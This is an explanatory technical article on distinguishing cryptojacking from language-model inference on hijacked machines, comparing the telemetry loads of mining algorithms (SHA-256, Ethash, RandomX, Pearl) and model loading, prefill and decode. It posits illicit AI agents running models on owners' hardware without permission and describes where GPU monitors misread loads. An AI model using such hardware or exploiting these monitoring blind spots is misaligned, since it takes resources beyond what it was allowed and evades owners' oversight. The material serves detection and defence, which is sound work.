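# Telling cryptomining from language-model inference on stolen hardware

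## What is being compared, and what can a monitor measure?

Cryptojacking means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machine without permission. The mining program, called a miner, repeats a proof-of-work calculation. It puts a block of data and a trial number through a mathematical function and checks whether the result falls below a target. It keeps trying new numbers until one succeeds, which earns coins. Every attempt uses electricity and nearly all fail, so a criminal who uses other people's computers keeps the coins while the owners pay for the power.

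A language model could use stolen hardware in much the same way. Running a trained model to produce text, which engineers call inference to distinguish it from training, also takes processor time that somebody has to pay for. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, and an illicit agent is one that runs on a machine without the owner's permission. If an illicit agent ran its model on that machine too, it would be taking processor time from the owner, as a miner does.

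Cryptomining is a useful precedent because miners and language models both have to put a physical load on the hardware to do their work, and the owner can measure that load without reading any code. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied how to detect covert training of AI models, and they describe detecting covert mining as a "conceptually very similar problem". They cite Gangwal and colleagues, who in 2019 trained classifiers on hardware performance counters to find hidden miners. The precedent is imperfect because Rahman and Tajdari studied training rather than inference, and a model's inference workload, unlike a miner's, depends on what someone asks of it.

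### What LLMjacking covers

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's language-model access or hardware without permission. The term covers quite different situations. For example, a thief may steal the keys to a victim's account with a commercial model provider and run up charges on it. The model runs in the provider's data centre, so the theft appears on the invoice and in the account's logs but doesn't change any counter on the victim's own machines.

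In another case, the victim runs a model server, and outsiders find a way to send it prompts. The model was already in memory, and the extra work is the kind the owner bought the graphics card for, so only its amount and timing are unusual.

An intruder can also install a model on the victim's hardware, which adds a new program, several gigabytes of weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and a new load. Only this case compares properly with a miner, because only an installed model puts something new on the machine. If an agent runs on a stolen machine but sends its prompts to a model elsewhere, the inference puts no load on the local graphics card.

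### Arithmetic and memory on a graphics card

Ordinary processors are well suited to mining some coins and can run small models, but the heavy work in both mining and inference is done on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU does the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once. It consists of many compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). NVIDIA makes the cards used in nearly all the research on this subject, and its A100 data-centre card has 108 SMs. According to Modular's *Streaming multiprocessors*, each SM typically contains units for integer and floating-point arithmetic, units for multiplying matrices (which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores), schedulers that issue instructions, and a little fast memory.

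That fast memory is tiny. The largest on-chip cache of an H100, the A100's successor, holds 50 megabytes. Most of a card's memory is video memory (VRAM), which sits off the chip and holds dozens or hundreds of gigabytes, as Baseten's *GPU Architecture* explains. A model's weights must be in video memory for it to run at full speed, and they have to move from there to the compute units each time the card uses them. Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate of that transfer, about 3.35 terabytes a second on an H100.

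A program can therefore run up against either of two limits. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online book that Austin and colleagues wrote at Google DeepMind in 2025, treats the running time of a calculation as roughly the larger of two times:

time = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A program is compute-bound if its arithmetic takes longer than moving its data. Otherwise it is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. Which applies depends on how many arithmetic operations the program performs for each byte it reads or writes. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), course slides from a supercomputing school at Argonne National Laboratory, expresses the same rule in terms of speed. A program runs at the lower of the card's peak arithmetic rate and the program's operations per byte times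 the memory bandwidth.

*What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian research centre imec, counts about 34 million operations and about as many bytes when a 4,096 by 4,096 table of two-byte numbers is multiplied by a single column of 4,096 numbers, or one operation per byte. *How To Scale Your Model* puts an H100's speed at about 989 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic would take about 0.03 microseconds and the reading about 10, leaving the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. A job becomes compute-bound on an H100 at about 298 operations per byte. Multiplying the same table by another of the same size passes that threshold, at 1,365 operations per byte, because the card can reuse each number thousands of times. The arithmetic then takes about 140 microseconds, against 30 for the data.

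That crossover, however, applies only to programs that use the matrix units. A program that never uses them becomes compute-bound at far fewer operations per byte. ATPESC's slides, written for scientific computing, give 5 to 10 operations per byte as typical of a machine. Mining is mostly integer work, so the figure of 298 does not apply to it, but the same reasoning does.

### The standard counters

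Telemetry is the set of readings that hardware reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings, taken once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. All come from NVML, the NVIDIA management library that the command-line tool nvidia-smi also uses. Every NVIDIA card since the Pascal generation of 2016 supplies them, so a defender with such a card can expect to have at least these nine. Polling them does not measurably slow the card.

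GPU utilization is the most widely quoted metric and the easiest to misread. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. The metric doesn't measure how much of the chip the kernels used.

Memory-bandwidth use and memory occupancy are different quantities with confusingly similar names. NVIDIA's "memory utilization" is the share of time in which the card was reading or writing its memory, which is a rough guide to bandwidth use. *GPU Metrics*, from the monitoring vendor Splunk, gives nearly the same name to occupancy, the percentage of the card's memory that is taken. A program that has loaded a model and is waiting for a prompt occupies gigabytes of memory but has a bandwidth reading near zero. A small program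 that repeatedly reads the same few megabytes could show the reverse. Some tools also break occupancy down by process, as zymtrace's *GPU Metrics* describes, so the owner can see which executable is using the memory.

Board power, measured in watts, is harder than utilization to drive up with a small amount of work. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded several loads on an NVIDIA L40S card, including two that both held utilization at 100% but differed in power by 112 watts. One multiplied matrices continuously and drew 349 watts. The other, an attack that hammers memory cells to corrupt their contents, drew 237 watts because memory bandwidth limited its speed and left the arithmetic units with less work.

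Temperature lags behind power. In the same experiment, the card took about two minutes of matrix multiplication to warm from idle to a steady 66°C, so temperature readings smooth out short bursts and add little to the power readings. They may still be useful as a check, since something is wrong with a card that reports low power while running hot.

The clock speeds of the compute units and the memory matter mainly because other readings depend on them. A card slows its clock when idle, so an idle second contains fewer clock cycles than a busy one, and some counters measure activity as a share of cycles rather than of time. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found readings of compute-unit activity that exceeded GPU utilization, which should be impossible if both measured time. Across three test applications, the raw figures for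 compute-unit utilization differed from a detailed profiler's by an average of 28 percentage points. Correcting for clock speed reduced the gap to about 2 points.

The last reading is traffic over PCIe, the link between the card and the rest of the computer (the host). It can reveal activity that the other readings don't show. One of the L40S loads imitated data theft and drew, if anything, less power than an idle card. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* identified it by combining that low power with an average of 603 kilobytes a second leaving the card.

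### A full reading on a nearly idle card

GPU utilization measures the share of time that a kernel is running, so a kernel that occupies a single compute unit can drive it to 100%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) demonstrated this on an A100 by running an empty loop on varying numbers of the card's 108 units. nvidia-smi can report full utilization even when the loop occupies only one unit, less than 1% of the chip.

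Ordinary users produce the same gap unintentionally. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 GPUs on a university cluster every tenth of a second for ten days in the fall of 2024. Half of the 7,399 jobs kept under 5% of the compute units active on average, and over 70% used less than a fifth of the video memory. A utilization reading of 100% on such a cluster is weak evidence that anything large is running, let alone anything illicit.

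Measuring the share of compute units that are active removes much of this error, and power data supports using this measure instead. Wassermann and colleagues compared four weeks of readings from 208 H100 cards with the cards' power draw. GPU utilization, as reported by nvidia-smi, had a correlation of 0.79 with power, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, while the share of active compute units had a correlation of 0.95.

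But according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a compute unit counts as active even when all its threads are waiting for data from memory. A card can therefore show full utilization and every compute unit active while its arithmetic units do very little, as in the single-column multiplication above. To detect this, a monitor has to measure which parts of the compute units are busy.

### Finer counters, and reading them together

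*Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) draws the same line between utilization, which shows only that a kernel is present, and readings that show how well it uses each part of the card. Two NVIDIA tools supply such readings continuously. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) is separate software that an administrator installs. GPM is a newer part of NVML that needs no extra installation but works only on the Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs, and later ones. Their definitions, from NVIDIA's *Profiling* and NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, overlap without being identical:

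| Reading | DCGM | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units active | Share of time with work resident, averaged over all units | Percentage of units busy |
| Matrix units active | Share of cycles in which the matrix units were active | Percentage of time spent on matrix operations |
| Integer units active | No separate reading; one field covers integer and single-precision work | Percentage of time spent on integer operations |
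| Memory active | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from video memory | Percentage of the theoretical maximum bandwidth |

The integer row matters most for identifying miners, because proof-of-work calculations consist largely of integer arithmetic. A defender who has only DCGM sees that arithmetic combined with ordinary floating-point work. zymtrace lists its matrix-unit reading as available only on data-centre cards, so the owner of a gaming PC may have only the standard nine. All these figures are averages over an interval. NVIDIA notes that a matrix-unit reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the compute units ran at full capacity for the whole interval, or that all of them did for a fifth of it.

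No single reading shows what a card is doing, and NVIDIA warns that one high value does not prove that a program is compute-bound or memory-bound. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines two readings, multiplying matrix-unit activity by clock speed to estimate how much arithmetic a card performs. KempnerPulse, a dashboard from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, uses several readings to sort each card into one of 12 categories. According to the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the program applies its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match. A card is "tensor-heavy compute" if its matrix units are at 50% or more and its compute units are at 60% or more. It is "memory-bound" if memory activity is at 50% or more and compute units are under 50%, and "compute-heavy" if compute units are at 80% or more and no earlier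 rule matched.

These rules classify the looping kernel correctly. Utilization is full but under 1% of the compute units are active, so the card falls into "busy, low SM use".

The KempnerPulse dashboard's rules work less well on a program that gives every compute unit something to do and then leaves it waiting for data. If a card shows 95% activity for its compute units, 75% for memory and 5% for its matrix units, it is close to its bandwidth limit, since NVIDIA's documentation puts the practical ceiling for memory activity at about 80%. But the "memory-bound" rule requires compute units to be under 50%, so the dashboard would label the card "compute-heavy". A miner that kept the compute units busy with integer arithmetic and didn't use the matrix units would get the same label, because KempnerPulse doesn't measure integer activity and has no category for mining.

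## What load does a cryptocurrency miner put on a machine?

A miner is compute-heavy only if arithmetic limits it, though people often describe all mining that way. Several coins' designers deliberately made memory the limit, and a coin launched in 2026 runs on the same matrix multiplication as a language model. The coins share an outer loop, which explains why a miner's load is so steady.

### The mining loop

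A miner starts with a job. Most miners join a pool, whose server sends each member the header of a candidate block (a short summary of the block's contents) and a target. The miner then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a trial number, called a nonce.
2. Put the header and the nonce through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random.
3. Compare the result with the target.
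4. Report the nonce to the pool if the result is low enough, and in either case go back to step 1.

The usual target requires a result that begins with a certain number of zeros. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, explain that the scheme's security depends on no method being faster than brute-force search. If the result must begin with 40 zero bits, a miner needs about a trillion attempts on average. Each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, so the search has no natural end, and a miner that has run for a week is no closer to a coin than one that started a second ago.

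A miner also generates its own trial numbers, so it can run without waiting for user input. A Bitcoin header contains a 32-bit nonce, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. A machine making 100 trillion attempts a second would exhaust them in 43 microseconds, so mining chips also vary other parts of the header. Bitcoin Optech (2026) describes a draft proposal to raise the number of spare bits in the version field from 16 to 24, partly because some devices had begun using 7 bits from the timestamp. With enough spare bits, the chips can keep working without new jobs from their controller.

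A new job arrives whenever another miner finds a block, which happens about every 13 seconds on Ethereum Classic and every two minutes on Monero. The miner switches to the new header and continues hashing. On Ethereum Classic, the hash function receives that header as a 32-byte number, so very little data passes between the host and the graphics card.

Every attempt also involves much the same work, and the hardware completes thousands or millions of attempts a second. Rahman and Tajdari took one reading per second, so any differences between attempts average out. The measured load stays flat for as long as the program runs, though not necessarily at full capacity, because an operator can run a miner below full speed.

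*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* measured a steady draw of 87.2 watts, with 0.5% variation, on an L40S card running a stand-in for a miner. That was double the card's idle draw but a quarter of its draw during continuous matrix multiplication. The card reported 0% utilization throughout, with its clock at maximum, and the paper treats this combination as characteristic of mining code.

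That last inference looks doubtful. NVIDIA counts any running kernel towards utilization, and a real miner runs one nearly all the time. The load is flat because of the loop, so it should be flat on real miners too. The 87 watts and the zero reading probably reflect the stand-in more than real mining.

### SHA-256 and the move to dedicated chips

Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, comes closest to the popular picture of mining as purely compute-bound work. It shuffles, adds and combines a few hundred bytes of integers in a fixed order. These fit in the processor's registers, so a graphics card running SHA-256 would read almost nothing from video memory. Its compute units would be busy with integer operations, while its memory would be idle and nearly empty.

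Thieves also rarely have reason to do this work on a graphics card. According to the design notes of RandomX, the algorithm behind the coin Monero, a conventional hash function always performs the same sequence of operations on its input data, and a specialized circuit can perform a fixed sequence more efficiently than a general processor. Such circuits are called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) lists Bitcoin, Dogecoin and Litecoin as coins that are profitable to mine mainly on ASICs, so a stolen graphics card mining them would compete with machines built only for that purpose.

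Designers who wanted people to mine on ordinary hardware had to remove the advantage of ASICs. According to Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), one of the most common ways to do this is to require a lot of memory, which is expensive to put on an ASIC. This is why most of the coins a defender is likely to find being mined on a general-purpose machine do not use purely arithmetical algorithms.

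### Ethash and the table in video memory

Ethash was Ethereum's mining algorithm, and close relatives of it still run on other coins. It requires a miner to keep a large table of pseudorandom data in memory. *ethereum.ethash*, the Ethereum Foundation's specification in code form, describes the steps of a single attempt. The miner hashes the header and the nonce to get 64 bytes, then duplicates them to make a 128-byte "mix". It uses the mix to pick a row of the table, reads 128 bytes there and blends them into the mix. It does this 64 times, then compresses the mix, hashes it once more and compares the result with the target.

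One attempt therefore reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes from unpredictable locations. An H100's 50-megabyte on-chip cache would hold only about 1% of Ethereum Classic's present table, so nearly every read goes to video memory. At 8,192 bytes per attempt, the card's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second limits it to about 409 million attempts a second, however fast its arithmetic units are.

Ethash does little arithmetic by comparison. Blending in 128 bytes takes one multiplication and one exclusive-or for each of 32 integers, or half an operation per byte. The hashing at the start and end raises the total to perhaps two or three operations per byte. A typical machine becomes compute-bound at 5 to 10, so Ethash is memory-bound. The general claim that mining is compute-bound is wrong for the family of coins that made GPU mining popular.

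An Ethash miner keeps a graphics card busy by running many attempts side by side, because each address within an attempt depends on the previous read. Most of the threads are waiting for data at any moment, but NVIDIA's counter still records this as activity, so the monitor KempnerPulse would probably label the miner "compute-heavy".

Memory occupancy is more informative because the table's size can be calculated. The table began at 1 GiB and grows by 8 MiB with each "epoch", a fixed number of blocks after which miners must rebuild it. An epoch originally lasted 30,000 blocks, but Ethereum Classic's *ECIP 1099* doubled that to 60,000 because the table's growth was making widely used cards obsolete. Ethereum Classic miners now rebuild the table about every nine days, which briefly interrupts the otherwise flat load.

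Kryptex's *DAG size calculator*, published by a mining pool, gave these sizes for 29 April 2026:

| Coin | Table size |
|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 4,280 MB |
| Ravencoin | 5,656 MB |
| Ergo | 6,094 MB |
| EthereumPoW | 7,456 MB |
| Conflux | 8,560 MB |

A card with less memory than the table needs cannot mine the coin, which already rules out 4 GB cards for all five. The table takes up the same amount of space on any larger card. An owner who finds an unknown program using slightly more memory than one of these figures, with memory activity near its maximum, has a fairly specific reason to suspect mining. However, the figures go out of date, and many legitimate programs also occupy 4 to 9 GB.

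### What the end of Ethereum mining changed

Ethereum was the main reason to mine on graphics cards. Its network ended mining on 15 September 2022, according to *Dagger-Hashimoto*, a page of Ethereum's documentation. The change, known as The Merge, replaced proof of work with a system in which participants put up money instead of computation.

To find out where the cards went, Kiffer and colleagues converted the hash rates of other coins (the attempts per second across each network) into Ethash equivalents, using the known speeds of 12 popular NVIDIA and AMD cards. At the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's former mining power had moved to other coins. The surge subsided within days, but at least 12% was still mining more than five months later, even though income per unit of computation had dropped by 87.7%. Judging by discussion forums, some miners stayed to speculate on future prices, to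 use the heat, or out of personal conviction. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, said they were turning their graphics cards over to AI and other high-performance computing.

A thief doesn't pay for the power, so he cannot mine at a loss. But the same stolen card earned about an eighth of what it had before, which made other uses, including selling access to a language model, more attractive by comparison. The drop also made ordinary processors more attractive relative to graphics cards.

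### RandomX and the ordinary processor

Monero's designers intended it to be mined on ordinary processors from the start. Under RandomX, which Monero has used since 30 November 2019, the miner hashes its input to produce a random program of 256 instructions, including integer arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and branches. It runs the program in a loop, uses the output to generate the next program, and repeats this through a chain of programs before taking a final hash. Because the operations change along with the data, a specialized chip built for a fixed sequence of operations is of little use.

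The chain also helps to keep the load even. Random programs take different amounts of time, and a miner might otherwise skip the slow ones. Because each program depends on the one before, a miner that skips one abandons the work already done on that chain. The total time for a chain varies proportionally less than the time for one program, and the remaining variation averages out on a processor that completes thousands of chains a second.

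RandomX uses a dataset of 2,080 MiB, which the processor's threads share. Each thread also needs 2 MiB of cache for its scratch work. A light mode needs only 256 MiB but is much slower. For an Intel Core i9-9900K, the RandomX README lists 1,160 hashes a second in light mode and 5,770 in full mode. Anyone mining seriously will use the full 2 GB, which excludes many of the small connected devices that make up large botnets.

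RandomX is hard to class as either compute-bound or memory-bound because its designers balanced the two. Each pass through the loop runs 256 instructions and reads 64 bytes from the dataset, which the processor requests in advance. The instructions take about as long as a typical memory access, 50 to 100 nanoseconds, so neither computation nor memory access delays the other for long.

Memory can still limit the hash rate, through the number of separate reads rather than the number of bytes. Each hash needs 16,384 reads, totalling 1 MiB. According to the design notes, each independently addressable group of memory banks can handle about 25 million random reads a second, enough for about 1,500 hashes a second. The i9-9900K's 5,770 hashes a second use only about 6 GB a second of bandwidth, while a single channel of the test machine's DDR4-3200 memory can deliver 25.6 GB a second when it reads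 in order. A monitor that measured only bandwidth would therefore show plenty of spare capacity.

Processor utilization can mislead as well. The i9-9900K can run 16 threads, but the README lists 8 as the best number for the full mode, because the chip's 16 MiB of shared cache has room for 8 threads at 2 MiB each. If the operating system averages utilization across all 16 threads, a miner running at full speed would show roughly 50%, too low to trigger an alarm set at 90%.

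The graphics card stays idle, so an owner who monitors only the graphics card is unlikely to find a Monero miner. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* lists 22,000 hashes a second at 105 watts for a Ryzen 9 5950X processor, against 3,500 at 285 watts for an RTX 3090 graphics card. By these figures, which are a calculator site's listings rather than controlled measurements, the processor computes about 17 times as many hashes per unit of energy.

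RandomX may come to require more work per hash. *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero Linking Privacy Upgrades Proof of Work Design* presents a second version of the algorithm as a response to dedicated mining machines such as Bitmain's Antminer X9. SChernykh's February 2026 test notes, in *RandomX v2 testing*, describe programs of 384 instructions instead of 256 and about 53% more operations per hash. A machine would compute fewer hashes per second, but the load would be just as continuous.

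### Pearl and mining by matrix multiplication

Defenders can no longer assume that heavy use of a card's matrix units points to AI or scientific work, because mining the cryptocurrency Pearl also uses them heavily. The coin's main network launched on 27 April 2026, according to the mining pool AlphaPool. Pearl uses cuPOW, a protocol that Komargodski and colleagues designed so that useful computation could double as mining.

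In cuPOW, the miner brings two matrices of its own choice, A and B. Hashing them together with the current job determines two noise matrices, E and F, and the miner then calculates

(A + E)(B + F) = AB + AF + E(B + F)

Without the noise, a miner could cheat by choosing matrices full of zeros and skipping the multiplication. But the noise must also be easy to remove, or getting the useful answer AB would take several multiplications instead of one. The designers build E and F from much thinner matrices, so calculating and subtracting the two unwanted terms takes little computation.

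Noise that is easy to compute with brings back the original problem, since a miner with all-zero matrices would only have to work out the easy product EF. The solution is to hash the intermediate results of a block-by-block multiplication instead of the final product, because a miner has to carry out the prescribed steps to obtain them. Someone with real matrices to multiply, such as an AI company, would get both the answer and a chance at a coin for little more computation than the answer alone requires.

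However, the protocol doesn't require the matrices to come from real AI work. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) examined the dominant mining program and found 4,803 text strings connected with mining by matrix multiplication and none connected with AI frameworks. Basu acknowledges that strings alone are weak evidence, because a programmer can remove or obscure them, but also mined successfully with random matrices. Running inference alongside mining would slow the mining by an estimated 10 to 30%, which gives miners a good reason to leave it out.

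Basu also used the two vendors' standard tools to record the load during mining on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X. They showed 95 to 100% utilization, 2.7 to 3.7 GB of video memory in use, and memory-bandwidth use below 30%. AlphaPool gives a similar memory figure, about 2 GB. The load is compute-bound because the matrices are large. Pearl uses 131,072 rows in practice, so each number takes part in that many multiplications, and the card can do a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches.

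In the same paper, Basu expects inference, by contrast, to occupy 16 to 40 GB, use 60 to 80% of memory bandwidth and have periodic phases of low compute, but did not run a language model to measure this. The bandwidth figure is also questionable, because the comparison is with inference on matrices as large as Pearl's, and multiplication at that size should be compute-bound whether a model or a miner does it. A small model could also fit within 3.7 GB, as Basu concedes.

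The paper is a preprint under review, and parts of it need correcting. It gives the return on mining with an RTX 3090 as -1% in one place and -72% in another, apparently because it used different coin prices, and it dates Pearl's launch to about March. Neither problem affects the load readings, but the paper includes no trace of the load over time, so the readings don't establish how steady it was.

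Even with these reservations, Pearl makes matrix-unit activity a less reliable sign of AI work. NVIDIA's matrix units can multiply the 8-bit integers that Pearl uses, so a well-written miner would probably run on them. KempnerPulse's rules would then label it "tensor-heavy compute", the same label a defender would expect for AI training. A separate reading of integer activity might still help, depending on whether it includes integer work inside the matrix units.

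Basu estimates Pearl's network at the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, although Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* reported that daily revenue from an RTX 5090 had already halved to $17.19. Pearl's reference software can also couple mining to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. On such a machine, the same matrix multiplications would be both inference and mining, so an investigator couldn't use them to separate the two, even in principle.

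### The families compared

Power is the least well documented of the four quantities. Basu's estimate of 112 megawatts for the whole network equals 350 watts per RTX 3090. Kryptex's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 D GPU* lists 425 watts for mining Pearl on that card, which is exactly its rated power. Both per-card figures look like specifications rather than meter readings. For Ethash, the L40S experiment provides indirect evidence, since its memory-bound load drew about a third less power than its compute-bound one.

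In the table, only Pearl's utilization, memory occupancy and bandwidth figures are readings from a running miner. The other figures come from the specifications and the calculations above, except where the source is marked as a listing or an estimate.

| Family | Utilization | Memory occupancy | Bandwidth use | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 (Bitcoin), if run on a GPU | Near 100% | Very low | Near zero | High, since arithmetic is the limit |
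| Ethash type | Near 100% | About 4.3 to 8.6 GB of video memory, depending on the coin | Near the practical maximum | Probably below that of a compute-bound load |
| RandomX (Monero) | GPU idle; processor can read about 50% at full mining speed | About 2 GB of system memory | Moderate; about 6 GB a second on an i9-9900K | 105 W listed for a Ryzen 9 5950X |
| cuPOW (Pearl) | 95 to 100% | 2.7 to 3.7 GB of video memory | Below 30% | About 350 W estimated for an RTX 3090 |

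## What load does a running language model put on a machine?

A miner repeats one calculation for as long as it runs, so a single set of readings describes it well, but a language model goes through stages that load different parts of the machine. The machine first loads the model's weights into memory. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. The example used here is one request to a model with 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 70B, on a single H100 card.

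### Loading the weights

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, or two bytes, 70 billion parameters need 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. People with limited hardware therefore often run quantized models, which store each weight less precisely. At 4 bits the same model needs 35 GB, plus a little for scaling factors.

Recent models range widely in size. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one with 31.75 billion parameters, which takes 63.5 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 16 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a 24 GB gaming card. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 688 billion, which would need 1,376 GB at 16 bits and 344 GB at 4 bits, more than four 80 GB cards can hold. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 2 GB, less than the Pearl miner that Basu measured.

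The weights travel from the disk through the host's memory and over PCIe to the card. During the transfer, PCIe traffic into the card and video memory use rise, while the matrix units are almost idle. The disk usually limits the transfer speed. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB a second, so 35 GB takes at least five seconds, long enough for a monitor that polls once a second to record several readings. An Ethash miner also fills gigabytes of video memory with a table, but the card can calculate that table instead of receiving it over PCIe.

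The transfer normally happens only once. A monitor that starts later will find 35 GB occupied and, until a prompt arrives, very little else.

### Prefill

During prefill, the prompt passes through the model's layers as a block. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model performs about 140 billion operations per prompt token. The card fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for all the tokens in the block, so a longer prompt requires more arithmetic but no more weight fetches.

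With 16-bit weights, prefill on a prompt of N tokens requires 2N operations for every two bytes of weights, or N operations per byte. The H100 becomes compute-bound at roughly 300 operations per byte, so prefill should be compute-bound for prompts longer than about 300 tokens. At its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the card could process at most about 7,000 prompt tokens a second, so a 10,000-token prompt would take at least 1.4 seconds.

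Timings by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, fit this account. They ran Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits on an A100. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives that card's peak as 312 trillion operations a second and its memory bandwidth as 2,039 GB a second, which puts the crossover at about 153 operations per byte. A 64-token prompt is well below the crossover, and reading it took 46 milliseconds, about as long as writing one token (45 milliseconds). In both cases the time was spent mostly on moving the weights from memory. A 4,096-token prompt is well above the crossover, and reading it took 1.24 seconds, which works out to about 211 trillion operations a second, or two-thirds of the card's peak.

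Very long prompts add to the load. The part of the model called attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the prompt's length. In *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B took 25.5 seconds to prefill a prompt of about 112,000 tokens on an A100 with Hugging Face's standard software.

They also report 3.54 seconds for the same prompt with vLLM, the serving program that Pearl miners can couple to their mining. This looks too fast, because an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least 1.8 quadrillion operations to read 112,000 tokens, even without counting attention, and an A100 would take 5.7 seconds to perform them at its theoretical peak. vLLM may have reused results stored during the warm-up run, which serving programs can do whenever a new prompt begins with text they have already processed. Wang and colleagues found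 that prefill time rises almost linearly with the number of tokens that have no stored results.

### The KV cache

Those stored results are the KV cache. For each token, every layer keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HAWK*, give a formula for the number of values stored. Multiplied by the bytes per value, it becomes, for one token:

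bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, which are parallel parts of the attention calculation. Its head dimension, the length of each list of numbers a head stores, is 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, and 100,000 tokens take about 33 GB. With 35 GB of weights, the total is 68 GB, which fits on one H100.

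Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and the same head settings as the Llama model, so its cache takes 262,144 bytes per token, or about 26 GB for 100,000 tokens. It has less than half as many parameters, but its cache is only a fifth smaller. An estimate of memory use from the parameter count alone can therefore be far too low when the text is long.

The same formula gives too high an estimate for some newer models. A.X K2 stores its keys and values in compressed form. The 31.75-billion-parameter model replaces some of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token.

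At 30 tokens a second, the Llama model's cache grows by about 10 MB a second, but vLLM and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, normally reserve the space when they start. Memory occupancy then rises to a plateau and stays there however much text the model processes, so a flat memory reading doesn't point to a miner.

### The decode speed limit

A model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before, so a single request gives it only one token to process at a time. For each token, it has to read all its weights. With 4-bit weights, it reads half a byte and does two operations per weight, or 4 operations per byte. An H100's arithmetic units could do about 75 times as much work in the time the data takes to arrive.

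Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) divides bandwidth by the size of the weights to get the maximum number of tokens a second. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) adds the KV cache, which the model also has to read for every token:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights read + bytes of KV cache read)

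An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so a model with 35 GB of weights can write at most about 96 tokens a second when the text is short. After 100,000 tokens, the card has to read another 33 GB for each new token, and the limit falls to about 49 tokens a second. The card still transfers data just as fast, so the bandwidth reading would stay much the same while the model wrote about half as quickly.

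The limit applies to one request served alone. Several requests processed together can share each reading of the weights, which matters when many agents use one model. *RUBATO* (2026) also excludes speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens with little computation and the full model checks them in a single pass.

The same rule gives much lower speeds on ordinary processors. A server processor with 200 GB a second of memory bandwidth could generate about 6 tokens a second with the 35 GB model. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) assumes 50 GB a second for a typical desktop or server processor, which would allow only 1.4 tokens a second. It also assumes about a trillion arithmetic operations a second, so arithmetic would limit speed only above 20 operations per byte. Decode at 4 bits needs far fewer than that, so memory bandwidth is still the limit.

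Prefill takes a long time on such a processor too. At a trillion operations a second, it can read about 7 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a 1,000-token prompt would keep it busy for more than two minutes. Operating systems generally count a thread as busy even while it waits for memory, so the cores in use should show high utilization in both phases.

Measured speeds come fairly close to the limit. The table's two edge-chip rows come from *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (2026), which ran quantized Qwen3.5 models on a small, low-power chip. The A100 row combines the timing from Wang and colleagues with the card's bandwidth.

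| Hardware | Weights | Bandwidth | Limit, tokens a second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, Qwen2.5-32B | 64 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 32 | 22 (70%) |
| Edge chip, small Qwen3.5 model | 1.67 GB | 64 GB/s | 38 | 30 (78%) |
| Edge chip, larger Qwen3.5 model | 5.39 GB | 64 GB/s | 12 | 9.8 (83%) |

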